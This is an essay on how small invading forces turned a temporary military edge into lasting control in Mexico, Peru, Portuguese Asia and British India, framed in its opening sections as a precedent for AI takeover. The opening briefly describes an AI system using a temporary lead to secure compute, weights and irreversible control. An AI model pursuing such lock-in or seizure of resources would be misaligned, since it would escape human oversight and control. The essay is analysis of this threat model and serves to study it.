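# How a temporary military edge becomes irreversible control: conquest in history and the case of AI

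## What does it mean to turn a temporary military edge into lasting control?

From the early sixteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, small European forces took territory from states with far more people and soldiers. Many began with a military edge, meaning an advantage in weapons, tactics or organisation that let them beat opponents they could not otherwise have beaten. Opponents then bought or copied the weapons, hired men who knew how to use them and changed how they fought, sometimes within ten years. Some invaders lost what they had won, while others stayed for centuries. When control survives after the edge that won it has gone, this is known as lock-in.

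The question now arises for artificial intelligence because an AI system might gain a lead that lasts only until rivals catch up or people find defences. The lead would matter far more if the system could use that time to secure control that would outlast the lead. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally take over large parts of the world. Such an AI system would need compute and model weights. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, kept in a file that anyone who holds it can copy to other machines. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (USCC, 2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress,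 counts weights among the values that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

### Winning, holding and keeping

Winning a battle, holding a territory and holding it once opponents have caught up are separate achievements. In 1500 the Portuguese commander Pedro Álvares Cabral bombarded the Indian port of Calicut and met no real return fire, but Vasco da Gama had to attack the town again two years later, according to *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008), a study of firearms in Asian warfare between 1500 and 1800. The study also mentions Filipe de Brito e Nicote, who had surprising success with a crew of mercenaries in lower Burma from 1599. He held territory, but his venture was over by 1613. At Melaka, on the Malay Peninsula, the Portuguese managed all three. They stormed the city in 1511 and built a stone castle, which was still part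 of the defences when the Dutch East India Company captured the city 130 years later.

Whether an invader keeps a territory depends partly on how much opponents would have to spend or suffer to remove him. They may be too weak to expel him, or strong enough but unwilling to spend or suffer that much. Khwaja 'Abdul Karim, a mid-eighteenth-century writer from Delhi, noticed that the Marathas, the leading military power of western India, did not dare to attack the European settlements of Calcutta and Chandernagore, even though they knew how much merchant wealth lay there. He attributed this to the unity of the Europeans.

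### Four conquests

**Mexico, 1519–21.** Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He entered Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until an uprising in the summer of 1520 forced the Spaniards to fight their way out. Cortés returned with a larger army in May 1521, and the city fell that summer. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, puts that army at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies.

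**Peru, 1532–72.** Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor at a meeting and later killed him. The Spaniards then governed through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards took another generation to gain complete control.

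In 1505 King Manuel of Portugal appointed Francisco de Almeida viceroy for India. Almeida's successor, Afonso de Albuquerque, took Goa in 1510 and Melaka in 1511. At Melaka he had 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies against a city of more than 100,000 people. The Portuguese wanted harbours from which to control trade, and left the inland empires alone.

The English East India Company, a trading company with its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to tax the province. By the mid-nineteenth century it had beaten or subordinated every major power in India. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) examines how a company of foreign merchants could do this, and its revenue figures are relevant to the model described later.

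The invaders' initial edge differed by region. In Mexico and Peru, they faced armies without guns or steel and defeated them too quickly for them to adapt much. In the Indian Ocean, their opponents already had both, so the sources on that region show most clearly how an edge shrinks over time.

### How quickly opponents caught up

In 1502, a Portuguese squadron of eighteen ships under Vicente Sodré met an Indian fleet of about twenty large vessels and seventy small ones off the Malabar coast. Sodré's ships sailed through the fleet in single file, firing as they went, then turned and did it again. The gunners aimed their heavy guns at the waterline and kept powder in measured bags so they could reload quickly. The Indian ships also carried many guns, but these were small and did no structural damage. So the Portuguese edge at sea was heavier guns and a drill for using them without coming close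 enough to board.

Six years later, at Chaul, a fleet from Mamluk Egypt with auxiliaries from Diu in Gujarat defeated a Portuguese fleet under Lourenço de Almeida, the viceroy's son. According to one contemporary account, a large gun holed his ship at the waterline and sank it, which was the Portuguese method. Historians disagree about how much this battle shows. The Portuguese were short of gunpowder that day, and in February 1509 they beat the same Mamluk force off Diu. Subrahmanyam and Parker reply that the Mamluks lost the second battle because their allies deserted them, not because of their gunnery. The siege of Goa in 1510 is firmer evidence, because attackers and defenders both used artillery and the Portuguese recovered many guns when they took the town.

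Albuquerque reported the change in two letters to the king in 1513. On 30 November he complained that the people he was fighting were "different now" and used artillery, arms and fortresses as the Portuguese did, but he gave no details. On 4 December he wrote that craftsmen in Goa were making cannon and matchlocks from iron better than Germany's. This second letter shows how good the local gunsmiths were, but it doesn't describe an enemy arsenal, because Goa was a Portuguese possession by then. Artisans were, however, moving between Goa and the neighbouring sultanate of Bijapur at that time.

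Knowledge of guns reached Indian rulers by several routes. Portuguese and other European deserters sold their services to rulers in the region, who employed perhaps 5,000 of them by 1600. Gunners and gun founders came from the Ottoman and Mamluk lands. Workshops in Bijapur developed their own iron and copper guns. Viceroy Almeida had warned the king that patrolling the Red Sea would not stop this, because Venetians and the Mamluk sultan's men were already building ships in Diu, where they had timber, metal and excellent craftsmen.

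Elsewhere in Asia, armies could catch up just as fast and go further. When the Manchus went to war with Ming China in 1618, they fought almost entirely as mounted archers against infantry with firearms. In a 1629 raid they captured European guns and a Chinese crew who knew how to cast them. Within two years they had forty new guns, and in 1631 they used bombardment and blockade to force a heavily fortified regional capital to surrender. Portuguese visitors brought handguns to Japan in 1543. By 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga had 3,000 men firing in volleys, about twenty years before any European army used the technique.

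However, an army can own a powerful weapon and still fight badly with it. At Raichur in 1520, the sultan of Bijapur brought at least 400 heavy guns and lost to the cavalry of Vijayanagara, his southern rival. Eaton (2009), in *'Kiss My Foot,' Said the King*, counts the battle as the earliest significant appearance of cannon in South Asia, though the fighting at Goa suggests an earlier date. Subrahmanyam and Parker quote him as saying that the gunners could not reload before the horsemen reached them, and that such a failure was a necessary step in learning to use field guns.

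Few rulers in India had adopted the European military model by about 1800, more than thirty years after British and French campaigns had demonstrated its superiority. Gordon examines why in *The limited adoption of European-style military forces by eighteenth century rulers*. Mysore, in the south, was an exception, and its rebuilt army badly frightened the East India Company in the 1770s and 1780s.

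Roy also notes that Indian states hired so many European officers in the later eighteenth century that the two sides' military knowledge converged, yet their battlefield results grew further apart. If the Company kept winning while its opponents learned what it knew, something other than that knowledge must explain its continued success.

### A model of control after the edge

A little arithmetic shows what the something might be. The numbers that follow are an illustration and not data.

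Let *m*, the multiplier, be the number of opponents that one unit of the invader's force can match. It falls towards 1 as the edge erodes. Let *H* be the invader's local strength: the forces, money and supporters he can use on the spot. Let *D* be the opposing strength, the forces that opponents can bring together against him. He keeps control while

*m* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose that *m* starts at 10, *H* at 1,000 and *D* at 8,000, and that *m* − 1 halves every ten years. The multiplier is then 5.5 after ten years and 3.25 after twenty. The table compares *m* × *H* with *D* in three cases.

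| Year | *m* | *H* and *D* fixed | *H* doubles each decade | *D* halves each decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 against 8,000 | 10,000 against 8,000 | 10,000 against 8,000 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5,500 against 8,000 | 11,000 against 8,000 | 5,500 against 4,000 |
| 20 | 3.25 | 3,250 against 8,000 | 13,000 against 8,000 | 3,250 against 2,000 |
| 30 | 2.125 | 2,125 against 8,000 | 17,000 against 8,000 | 2,125 against 1,000 |

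With *H* and *D* fixed, the invader loses control when *m* drops to 8, before the end of the fourth year. If *H* doubles each decade, its growth exactly cancels the halving of the excess, so *m* × *H* equals 9,000 plus the current value of *H* and stays well above 8,000. If *D* halves each decade, the invader's margin shrinks from 2,000 towards 1,000 but does not disappear.

Lock-in in the strict sense takes longer. Once the edge is gone, *m* is 1 and the condition becomes *H* > *D*. In both successful cases, *H* doesn't reach *D* until year 30, at 8,000 each in one and 1,000 each in the other, so an invader who lost his whole edge in year 20 would still fall. The edge gives the invader time, and he has to raise the ratio of *H* to *D* before that time runs out.

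The Company's accounts show something similar happening more slowly. Roy puts the revenue of British India at £3 million in 1764, £8 million in 1800, £13 million in 1818 and £21 million in 1853. From 1764 to 1800, revenue took about 25 years to double. In the model, an *H* that grew at that pace against a fixed *D* of 8,000 would fail in just under seven years. But the revenue of one of the Company's rivals, the Peshwa, who headed the Maratha states, fell from £4 million in 1765 to £1.6 million shortly before the Company annexed his territory in 1818. Revenue is a rough measure of strength, and part of the Company's gain came from the annexations themselves. Still, both terms moved in its favour at once, and neither had to move as fast as in the table.

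Five main factors changed the balance in the inequality. An invader who captured a ruler's revenue could pay more soldiers, which raised *H*. Local allies and settlers also raised *H*, and an ally who switched sides reduced *D* as well. A fortress let a small *H* hold out against a larger *D*. It acted as a second multiplier that applied only in defence and lasted until opponents learned to capture fortresses. Population collapse lowered *D*, but deaths among allies and taxpayers also lowered *H*. The smallpox that swept Mexico in 1520, for example, killed people on every side.

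Among other simplifications, the model gives local allies the same multiplier as the invader's own men and assumes that *m* only falls, although an invader may renew his edge. In a Caltech interview, *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes European conquest chiefly to gunpowder technology, which he argues European rulers kept improving because they spent so heavily on fighting one another. Other historians dispute that this technology was the main cause. Subrahmanyam and Parker write that Europeans took Bengal with deceptive ease in the 1750s but found such conquests far harder in the following decades, as Asian armies adapted. In their account, the balance tilted decisively only when Europeans added industrial power. British rule in the nineteenth century therefore rested partly on a new edge as well as on gains made with the old one,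 so lock-in explains only part of it.

### Irreversible for whom, and for how long

None of these conquests was literally irreversible. Spain lost Mexico in 1821 and Britain left India in 1947. The word "irreversible" is useful only as a matter of degree. Control is more nearly irreversible the more its opponents would have to sacrifice to remove it, and the longer that sacrifice is more than they are able or willing to make. Spanish rule lasted three centuries, which is a long time by that measure, and for the people who lived and died under it, it was in effect permanent.

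The answer also depends on whose control is in question. Cortés was acting against orders, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and absorbed it into his army. Pizarro's followers fought a civil war among themselves before the conquest of Peru was finished. Rivals at home manoeuvred Albuquerque out of his post. The East India Company won an empire but had to hand it over to the British Crown in 1858. In each case the conquerors had a much weaker hold than the state behind them.

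States also lost their conquests to one another. The Dutch took Melaka from Portugal in 1641 and kept it rather than returning it to the Malay sultans whom Albuquerque had driven out. Mexican independence likewise ended Spain's rule without restoring the Aztec state.

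## What did invaders gain by capturing a ruler and his revenue?

On 15 November 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca, a town in the northern highlands of Peru, with 106 foot soldiers, 62 horsemen, four cannon and twelve harquebuses (early handguns). Atahualpa, who had just won the Inca civil war, had his army outside the town. Pizarro had promised that he came in peace, and the next day the emperor entered the main square with several thousand attendants, many of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked, killing two or three thousand people and losing one slave, and took Atahualpa alive.

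Sixteen guns can't have done most of the killing, although Kokotajlo attributes it to a volley of gunfire. He later told an audience, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that these guns took two minutes to reload and that the conquistadors mostly fought with swords. The army outside the town still vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, but it held back. The strange weapons may have frightened its commanders, and an attack might have got the emperor killed.

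### What a captive emperor supplied

Atahualpa's subjects went on obeying him in captivity, even when an order did the Spaniards no good. From prison he ordered the killing of his half-brother Huascar, who had lost the civil war, and his men carried it out. Pizarro could otherwise have used Huascar as a replacement for Atahualpa or a counterweight to him. A captor can send orders through a captive ruler, but the ruler can also send orders against his own enemies.

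Atahualpa also supplied money. He saw how much the Spaniards wanted gold and offered to fill one room with gold and another with silver in return for his freedom. His people collected the metal and carried it to Cajamarca, so Pizarro did not have to find it or fight for it. *An Account of the Conquest of Peru*, by Sancho, a member of the expedition, begins with the treasure that came from Cuzco and the fifth of it that went to the king.

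While the ransom was coming in, small parties of Spaniards could travel the country under the emperor's protection and learn where its roads and towns lay. *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, by Xeres, Astete and colleagues, includes Astete's account of one such expedition, to the great coastal shrine of Pachacamac. Meanwhile, Pizarro's party grew from 168 men at Cajamarca to 250 to 300 when it fought its way into Cuzco in November 1533, accompanied by 40,000 or more indigenous allies.

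These gains could not last. The gold within reach was limited, and the Spaniards needed their guide less once they knew the roads. People obeyed a captive emperor partly because they expected him to be free again, which became harder to believe the longer he was held. His generals could also use the delay to gather men.

The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in July 1533, about eight months after seizing him. According to Sancho's opening chapter heading, Atahualpa had declared himself free of his promise to fill a house with gold and was planning treason. In other accounts, the Spaniards killed him before he had delivered all the gold. The charge is weak evidence of a plot because it came from men who had already taken the ransom and needed a reason to kill him.

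### Puppet rulers and a rival throne

Pizarro still needed someone the Incas would obey, so he crowned another member of the royal family, Túpac Huallpa, who died within three months. He then chose Manco Inca, a half-brother of Atahualpa aged about eighteen. Manco had reason to accept, because he belonged to the Cuzco branch of the family, which had lost the civil war, and the Spaniards were driving Atahualpa's generals out of Cuzco.

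Manco cooperated for about two and a half years. Pizarro's brothers mistreated him, and one, Gonzalo, abducted and raped Manco's wife, Cura Ocllo. Manco escaped, raised an army and laid siege to Cuzco on 6 May 1536. Another brother, Hernando, held the city for ten months with a garrison of Spaniards and Indian auxiliaries. Manco's followers eventually lost heart and he withdrew.

Pizarro had crowned Manco because people would obey him, and many still obeyed him when he changed sides. Any puppet ruler can turn against the people who installed him, and the more authority he has, the more useful he is to them and the more dangerous he is if he turns.

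The Spaniards replaced Manco with another brother, Paullu. From 1537 there were two Incas, one in Cuzco with Spanish backing and one at Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the north-west. Vilcabamba survived for 35 years. Spaniards killed Manco in 1544, and three of his sons ruled in turn after him. A treaty of 1566 made Vilcabamba a vassal of Spain. In 1572 the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, sent a force that captured the last of the sons, Túpac Amaru, and the Spaniards executed him in Cuzco.

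For most of those 35 years, the Spaniards governed most of Peru without controlling the Inca whom the resistance recognised. They had badly needed an emperor in 1532, but by the 1540s they could govern with a minor one or none at all.

### Did Cortés control Moctezuma?

Pizarro may have been copying Cortés, who supposedly did the same thing in Mexico thirteen years earlier. BookPage's *The conquest, revised* (2018) gives the traditional story, in which Cortés marched into Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519 and a weak and fearful Moctezuma surrendered his empire almost at once. In that story his own people later stoned him to death, though in Kokotajlo's version the Spaniards murdered him.

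Matthew Restall, a historian of Mesoamerica, argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* that Moctezuma's surrender to Cortés never happened. He told Publishers Weekly in *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that many of the supposed facts he checked were false, and that people had invented or spread them five hundred years ago. According to Shelf Awareness' *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), the story of the surrender rests on a self-serving letter from Cortés to the king and a questionable translation of Moctezuma's speech. Cortés had a motive to invent a surrender, because if the emperor had already handed over his realm, Cortés could present his unauthorised war as the suppression of a rebellion.

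Restall also reverses the relationship between the two men. In his account, Moctezuma manipulates the Spaniards, while Cortés is, in the words of a HistoryNet review, "in control of nothing and no one". But according to Eakin (2018), in *Book Review*, Restall still presents letting Cortés into the city as a miscalculation that led to Moctezuma's death and the loss of his empire.

Some evidence points the other way. In the discussion that follows Kokotajlo's talk, a commenter points out that three accounts agree that the Aztecs said they had long awaited the return of their rightful rulers. The accounts come from Cortés, the soldier Bernal Díaz and the Florentine Codex, a history that a Spanish friar compiled with indigenous scholars. But the commenter adds that nobody can tell whether the Aztecs meant the statement literally, and they may have said it out of politeness to their guests.

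If Cortés ruled through Moctezuma, he did so for less than eight months before losing the city. If Moctezuma was still in charge and treating the Spaniards as guests, they gained lodging and knowledge of the capital but little obedience. In either case, Moctezuma could not or would not stop the uprising of 1520, and Cortés had to besiege Tenochtitlan without him the following year. Mexico is therefore poor evidence that capturing a ruler gives an invader control of his state. The argument depends mainly on Peru, where people clearly obeyed Atahualpa's orders after his capture.

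### The encomienda

The Aztec and Inca states already took tribute and labour from millions of people. The Spaniards diverted much of this to themselves through the encomienda, which granted one Spaniard the tribute and labour of a named group of indigenous people, but no title to their land. In return, he was supposed to protect them, have them taught Christianity and report with his weapons when the governor called.

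*The War of Chupas*, a sixteenth-century chronicle in modern translation (Cieza de León, 1918), begins with Pizarro going to the province of Arequipa to found a city and divide the Indians among the men who would stay there as citizens. These grants gave each man an income for as long as he remained, so Pizarro had a garrison that he did not have to pay himself.

At first this required very little new government. Villagers could go on delivering cloth or maize to the same local lord and working the same turns of labour, but the lord now passed the proceeds to a Spaniard instead of an imperial official. The Spaniard did not need to know the language, count the households or decide who owed what, because the lord already did all of that. Another commenter in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk gives a similar account, in which the conquerors left local power structures mostly intact, worked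 through local elites, reused the existing tribute and labour systems, and took a very long time to establish more direct control. The commenter adds that the Aztecs had conquered part of this territory, so there the Spaniards replaced one empire with another. A forum comment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but Cieza's account of Arequipa is consistent with it.

The encomienda worked best where people were already used to paying an earlier state, and it offered far less among peoples with no central ruler. Its yield also depended on how many people were alive to pay, and that number fell steeply in the sixteenth century. Encomiendas also gave the conquerors something to fight each other for, and *The War of Chupas* is one of Cieza's books on the civil wars between Spaniards in Peru.

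### The diwani of Bengal

The East India Company also began by controlling rulers. After Plassey it installed and removed the nawabs, the provincial rulers of Bengal, and took money and privileges from each new one. Mir Qasim, whom the Company had made nawab in 1760, tried to recover control of the province's taxes and, like Manco Inca, went to war with the invaders who had installed him. He allied with the nawab of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, and the Company defeated all three at Buxar on 23 October 1764.

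This time the Company took the revenue, by a decree in which the emperor, Shah Alam, gave it the diwani, the right to collect revenue, for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative?*, an article on the grant, dates the decree to 12 August 1765. The decree described the grant as a "free gift", and the Company's governor, Robert Clive, received it at the emperor's court in Allahabad. Shah Alam had lost the war and had little power left, but his decree could still make a foreign company the lawful tax collector of three provinces.

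According to *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2020), the Company took full control of Bengal's finances and paid an allowance to the nawab and his court. The nawab's officials still ran much of the civil administration. Taxes still passed through the zamindars, landlords who collected them from the peasants. Roy writes that the Company's administrators considered removing these middlemen but agreed that it would be unwise.

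Roy puts the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa at £2.6 million in 1764, the year before the grant. By 1795 Bengal was yielding £5.8 million, or about £52 per square mile. The Peshwa's territory was slightly larger but yielded £4 million in 1800, or £33 per square mile. These comparisons are rough because Roy took the figures from separate records, but the Company had clearly acquired one of the best tax bases in India.

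### Famine and rescue

Roy finds no dramatic increase in revenue just after 1765, and says that the Bengal famine of 1769–70 destroyed some of the early gains. Monckton Jones (1918) calls the seven years after the grant the worst in the country's history and blames Clive's dual system, in which the Company took the taxes but left much of the governing to others. Monckton Jones wrote the book to improve the reputation of Warren Hastings, who ended that system in 1772, and so had some reason to make the preceding years look bad. But the famine did fall in those years, and the Company had taken a government's income without accepting its duties.

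In 1772 the Company came close to bankruptcy and had to ask the British government for help, even though it controlled the taxes of a rich province. Between 1767 and 1784, Nogues-Marco writes, Parliament repeatedly intervened in the Company's affairs in exchange for financial relief. The Regulating Act of 1773 aimed to improve its management, and an accompanying act capped dividends and regulated the use of profits and revenue to reduce its debt. From 1784 a government board controlled the revenues of its Indian territories. The Company lost part of its independence, but without a wealthy state behind it, it might have lost Bengal.

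Nogues-Marco cites an estimate that land revenue in Bengal and Orissa was 20 per cent higher in real terms in the early 1790s than in 1757. In 1795 Henry Colebrooke, an assistant collector for the East India Company, calculated that cultivators in some districts paid more than half of their gross produce.

### From taxes to regiments and cargoes

The Company's charters of 1793 and 1813 set the order in which it had to spend its Indian revenue. After paying the costs of collection, it had to fund the army and navy, then interest on debts in India, then the civil and commercial establishments, and then goods to ship to Britain.

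Most of the money went on soldiers. In 1796–97 direct military spending took 81 per cent of the revenue of Bengal, Bombay and Madras, by Roy's calculation. If the share was the same in 1800, when British India raised £8 million, the Company was spending about £6.5 million a year on its forces, well over the Peshwa's entire revenue. Most of the troops were sepoys, Indian soldiers commanded by a small number of European officers. The Company had 3,000 men at the battle of Plassey and a standing army of 153,000 in 1808. The first figure covers only one battle, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the army grew enormously.

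Regular revenue also let the Company make promises its rivals could not keep. In Madras a soldier could retire on half pay after 22 years, while the Bengal army settled veterans on land grants. Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, was so short of money that he paid his cavalry for fewer days and expected them to make up the difference by plunder. Roy found no record of a pension plan in any Indian army.

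The East India Company also used Indian taxes to buy the goods it shipped home, which a trading company would normally have had to pay for by sending silver or goods to India. Nogues-Marco calls these purchases "unrequited exports", meaning goods for which Britain did not pay. She counts them as one of three channels through which Company rule drained wealth from India, along with land taxes and spending on the army and administration. Roy has called this drain hard to define and harder to measure. They disagree about the effect on India's economy, but neither doubts that the taxes strengthened the Company.

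Even so, the Company could not pay for its wars out of income, so it borrowed. It raised 90 per cent of its war finance in India, although credit in England cost about half as much. Lenders were willing to advance several years' revenue at once because the Company's taxes were dependable. The loans paid for regiments, the regiments took territory, and taxes from the territory helped to pay the interest. Interest-bearing debt rose from 120 per cent of annual revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809, then fell to 200 per cent by 1833. The borrowing was a gamble, because a major defeat around 1809 could have left the Company with the debts but without the land whose taxes were supposed to cover them.

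The Company's rivals borrowed in the same money market but had a poorer tax base. In the 1760s debt payments consumed about a third of the Peshwa's net income. The Company's debt payments took close to 20 per cent of its revenue at the start of the 1810s and 12 per cent by the end of the decade. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* reports that by the end of the eighteenth century Bengal was producing a surplus of 25 million rupees a year, while the Maratha commander Mahadji Scindia struggled to get 1.2 million from his lands in Malwa. Scindia complained that he could not assemble an army or fight a war without money.

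Rich land does not fully explain this, because the nawabs had held the same land and lost it. Roy argues that the Company changed the position of the landlords, or zamindars. Earlier rulers had sent armed men to a zamindar who failed to pay, but they rarely took his estate. In 1793 the Company fixed the land tax in Bengal permanently and recognised the zamindars' rights as property they could sell or bequeath. If a zamindar did not pay, the Company sold his land. Each zamindar now had valuable property that the Company's rule protected and that he could lose by defaulting.

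The Maratha central government, by contrast, was losing revenue. It paid commanders by granting them the revenue from land, so each new war left it with less. One officer wrote that the Peshwa could no longer collect his own taxes by the time he allied with the British.

### The person or the revenue

Invaders benefited from revenue for much longer than from control of a ruler. Atahualpa was useful to the Spaniards for eight months, Moctezuma for about as long at most, and Manco Inca for two and a half years before he turned on them. The East India Company drew on Bengal's taxes for 93 years, and the British Crown for almost 90 more.

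In the inequality *m* × *H* > *D*, a captive emperor kept *D* low because his armies hesitated to attack, but all of that benefit could disappear in a day if he died or escaped. Revenue added to *H* every year, and the invader could spend it on whatever he lacked, including the weapons and officers that his opponents were also buying. Revenue was also harder to lose. Manco could take his authority with him when he left Cuzco, but no single headman, landlord or clerk could take away a tax system, and most of them would keep working for whoever protected their share.

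Invaders still needed rulers to get the money. Atahualpa ordered the collection of his own ransom, and the Company's title to Bengal came from Shah Alam, the emperor it had just defeated. A captured dynasty could also remain a danger. In 1857, the Company's sepoys mutinied, marched to Delhi and proclaimed Shah Alam's grandson their leader. The British put down the rising, exiled him to Burma and went on collecting the land tax.

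## How did local allies help invaders win, and how did they become subjects?

By July 1520 Cortés had lost both his captive emperor and the Aztec capital, and he had no regular income in Mexico. He could return in 1521 because other Mesoamerican states gave him an army. Historians disagree about its size, partly because chroniclers often counted captains instead of men, and a captain's squadron had either 200 or 400 soldiers. The forty captains from Cempoala, a city near the Gulf coast, could therefore mean 8,000 men or 16,000. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) counts 904 Europeans and some 75,000 allies in the final campaign, which is close to the bottom of the common range of 80,000 to 200,000 allies. In *Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007), Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall give about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 allies, possibly more. The allied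 share of the army is much less doubtful. Kokotajlo puts it at 98 per cent, and all of these estimates give that share or more.

Many of the people who helped the Spaniards did not fight. Cempoala's ruler supplied 400 porters, and the soldier Bernal Díaz wrote that until then the Spaniards had carried their own bags. Local people also cooked, guided the army and carried messages. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, and Cortés attacked it with thirteen small armed galleys. He had them built some fifty miles away, and allies carried them to the lake in pieces. Hoffman writes that allies also cut gaps in the causeways during the siege so that the galleys could pass through.

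The allies had plans of their own. Cempoala's ruler told Cortés that the neighbouring town of Tizapancingo was full of Aztec warriors, and sent 2,000 men with him to attack it. When they arrived, the Spaniards found that the ruler was using them to settle an old quarrel. Lords from Cempoala also chose Cortés's route to Tenochtitlan. They led him through Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, although another ruler had advised him to go through Cholula, which was subject to the Aztecs.

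### What Tlaxcala wanted and what it received

Tlaxcala was a confederation of four small states east of the Aztec capital. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* puts its population in 1519 at about 150,000 and says the Aztecs had blockaded it but never made it submit. Its rulers fought Cortés three times and made terms only after failing to beat him. In Oudijk and Restall's reconstruction, they reasoned that strangers who had survived three battles might help them defeat the Aztecs, after which Tlaxcala could build its own empire, and that if the alliance failed, Tlaxcala could go on resisting the Aztecs as before. Some Tlaxcalans wanted to keep fighting, and Oudijk and Restall think they might eventually have driven the Spaniards back to the coast.

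Nobody knows exactly what Cortés promised. Tlaxcalans later claimed he had offered them exemption from tribute, a share of the conquered land and half the spoils. Spanish records contain little evidence for this, and Tlaxcala began to press for the exemption only in the 1560s. But Mesoamerican conquerors customarily divided land among the captains who fought for them, so Tlaxcala's rulers may have expected a share whether or not Cortés promised one.

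The Spanish Crown gave Tlaxcala the title of a "very noble and loyal" city. It granted coats of arms to its nobles, allowed some of them to carry weapons and wear Spanish dress, and confirmed its indigenous government. The historian Charles Gibson argues in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that many of these privileges were merely honorary. The most valuable one, exemption from tribute, never took effect, and Tlaxcalans paid every year from 1521. The Crown also excused them from compulsory labour outside their province, but they still had to work in the Atlixco valley and on the cathedral at Puebla. Gibson suspects that the Tlaxcalans won these grants with a doctored history, since their petitions to Philip II apparently left out their battles against the Spanish in 1519.

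In about 1550 an indigenous council still ran the province of Tlaxcala, and few Spaniards lived there. By 1600 officials had granted much of its land to outsiders in defiance of royal decrees, and the newcomers' cattle were damaging crops. The Crown was demanding more tribute from fewer people. When the council could not pay, its officers went to prison, and for many months the province had no working government.

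In 1560 the council refused the viceroy's request for families to settle the northern frontier. By 1590 its position had weakened, and when the viceroy asked again, it sent some 1,500 men, women and children, although two of Tlaxcala's rulers would not take part and filed lawsuits. Some of the settlers may have been glad to go, since the Crown offered them exemption from tribute and the right to ride horses. Gibson writes that some Tlaxcalans saw the northern colonies as an escape. Those who stayed behind kept petitioning. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* includes a collection of royal concessions to Tlaxcala dated 1732–1808.

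Allies who moved away sometimes did better. Many thousands of people from central Mexico and Oaxaca invaded Central America with a few hundred Spaniards in 1524–28. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew 2012) follows the descendants of those who settled at Ciudad Vieja in Guatemala. Spanish law treated them as Indians, but they had privileges that their Maya neighbours lacked. The allies had suffered heavy losses in the wars. Of the 300 indigenous soldiers who set out on one expedition to San Salvador, 140 came back. Not all such soldiers were volunteers. Spaniards took some on campaign in chains and drafted others from their own encomiendas.

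In Peru, Pizarro had no local allies when he captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca, but he soon gained the support of the Huanca, who lived in the Mantaro valley on the road to Cuzco. The Incas had conquered them two or three generations earlier. From 1533 the Huanca gave the Spaniards food, porters and soldiers. Their lords used knotted cords to record what they had supplied, and presented the accounts to the royal court in Lima around 1560. The lords obtained coats of arms and some personal favours, but their people still had to pay tribute.

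Atahualpa's army had massacred many Cañari, a people from what is now southern Ecuador, during the civil war. The Cañari fought for the Spaniards around Quito and helped hold Cuzco against Manco Inca in 1536. Those who settled in Cuzco served the Spanish authorities as guards and paid no tribute. Like the Mexicans in Guatemala, they were a minority among people they had helped conquer. They were too few to threaten the Spaniards and had good reason to fear their neighbours, so the Spaniards could favour them at little expense or risk.

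### Why the allies did not turn on the Spaniards

After Tenochtitlan fell, the indigenous allies who had helped take it could have killed every Spaniard in Mexico. But uniting as "Indians" to do so would have made little sense to them, because they were loyal to their own city-states. In 1520 Matzatzin, the ruler of Tepexi, south-east of the Aztec capital, supposedly conquered some twenty towns in the name of the king of Spain. Most of them already paid him tribute, but the Aztecs had been taking the larger share. The story comes from a petition that his grandson made in 1584 to gain exemption from tribute, so the grandson had a motive to exaggerate. No Spanish chronicler mentions these conquests, but Oudijk and Restall find the account credible, partly because witnesses from the conquered towns supported it.

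After their fall, the Aztecs also became a source of soldiers for the Spaniards and joined the expeditions to Guatemala and Honduras. Tlaxcala was now one supplier among many. When the viceroy marched against an uprising in western Mexico in 1541, he took Aztecs, Tlaxcalans, Texcocans, men from Chalco and others, perhaps 30,000 in all. Francisco Acacitli, a lord from the Chalco region, dictated an account of the campaign that puts the Tlaxcalans among the first to desert, though he wanted to show off his own men's loyalty and may have been unfair. The viceroy still won, whereas Cortés could hardly have managed without Tlaxcala twenty years earlier.

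As the allies competed for Spanish favour, the Spaniards became the judges of their disputes. When smallpox killed allied leaders, Cortés could replace them with men loyal to him. Towns took their quarrels over land to Spanish courts and their claims for reward to the king, and each time they accepted his right to decide. The Spaniards could also replace their losses from overseas, while epidemics kept reducing the number of soldiers the allies could raise.

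An invented example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose an empire has a strength of 120. An invader has 5 units of his own troops and a multiplier *m* of 8, which gives him a strength of 40. Three allies, who fight without the multiplier, add 30 each. The coalition's total of 130 is enough to win, but if any one ally leaves, the total falls to 100 and the coalition loses. Each ally can therefore demand a lot in return for staying.

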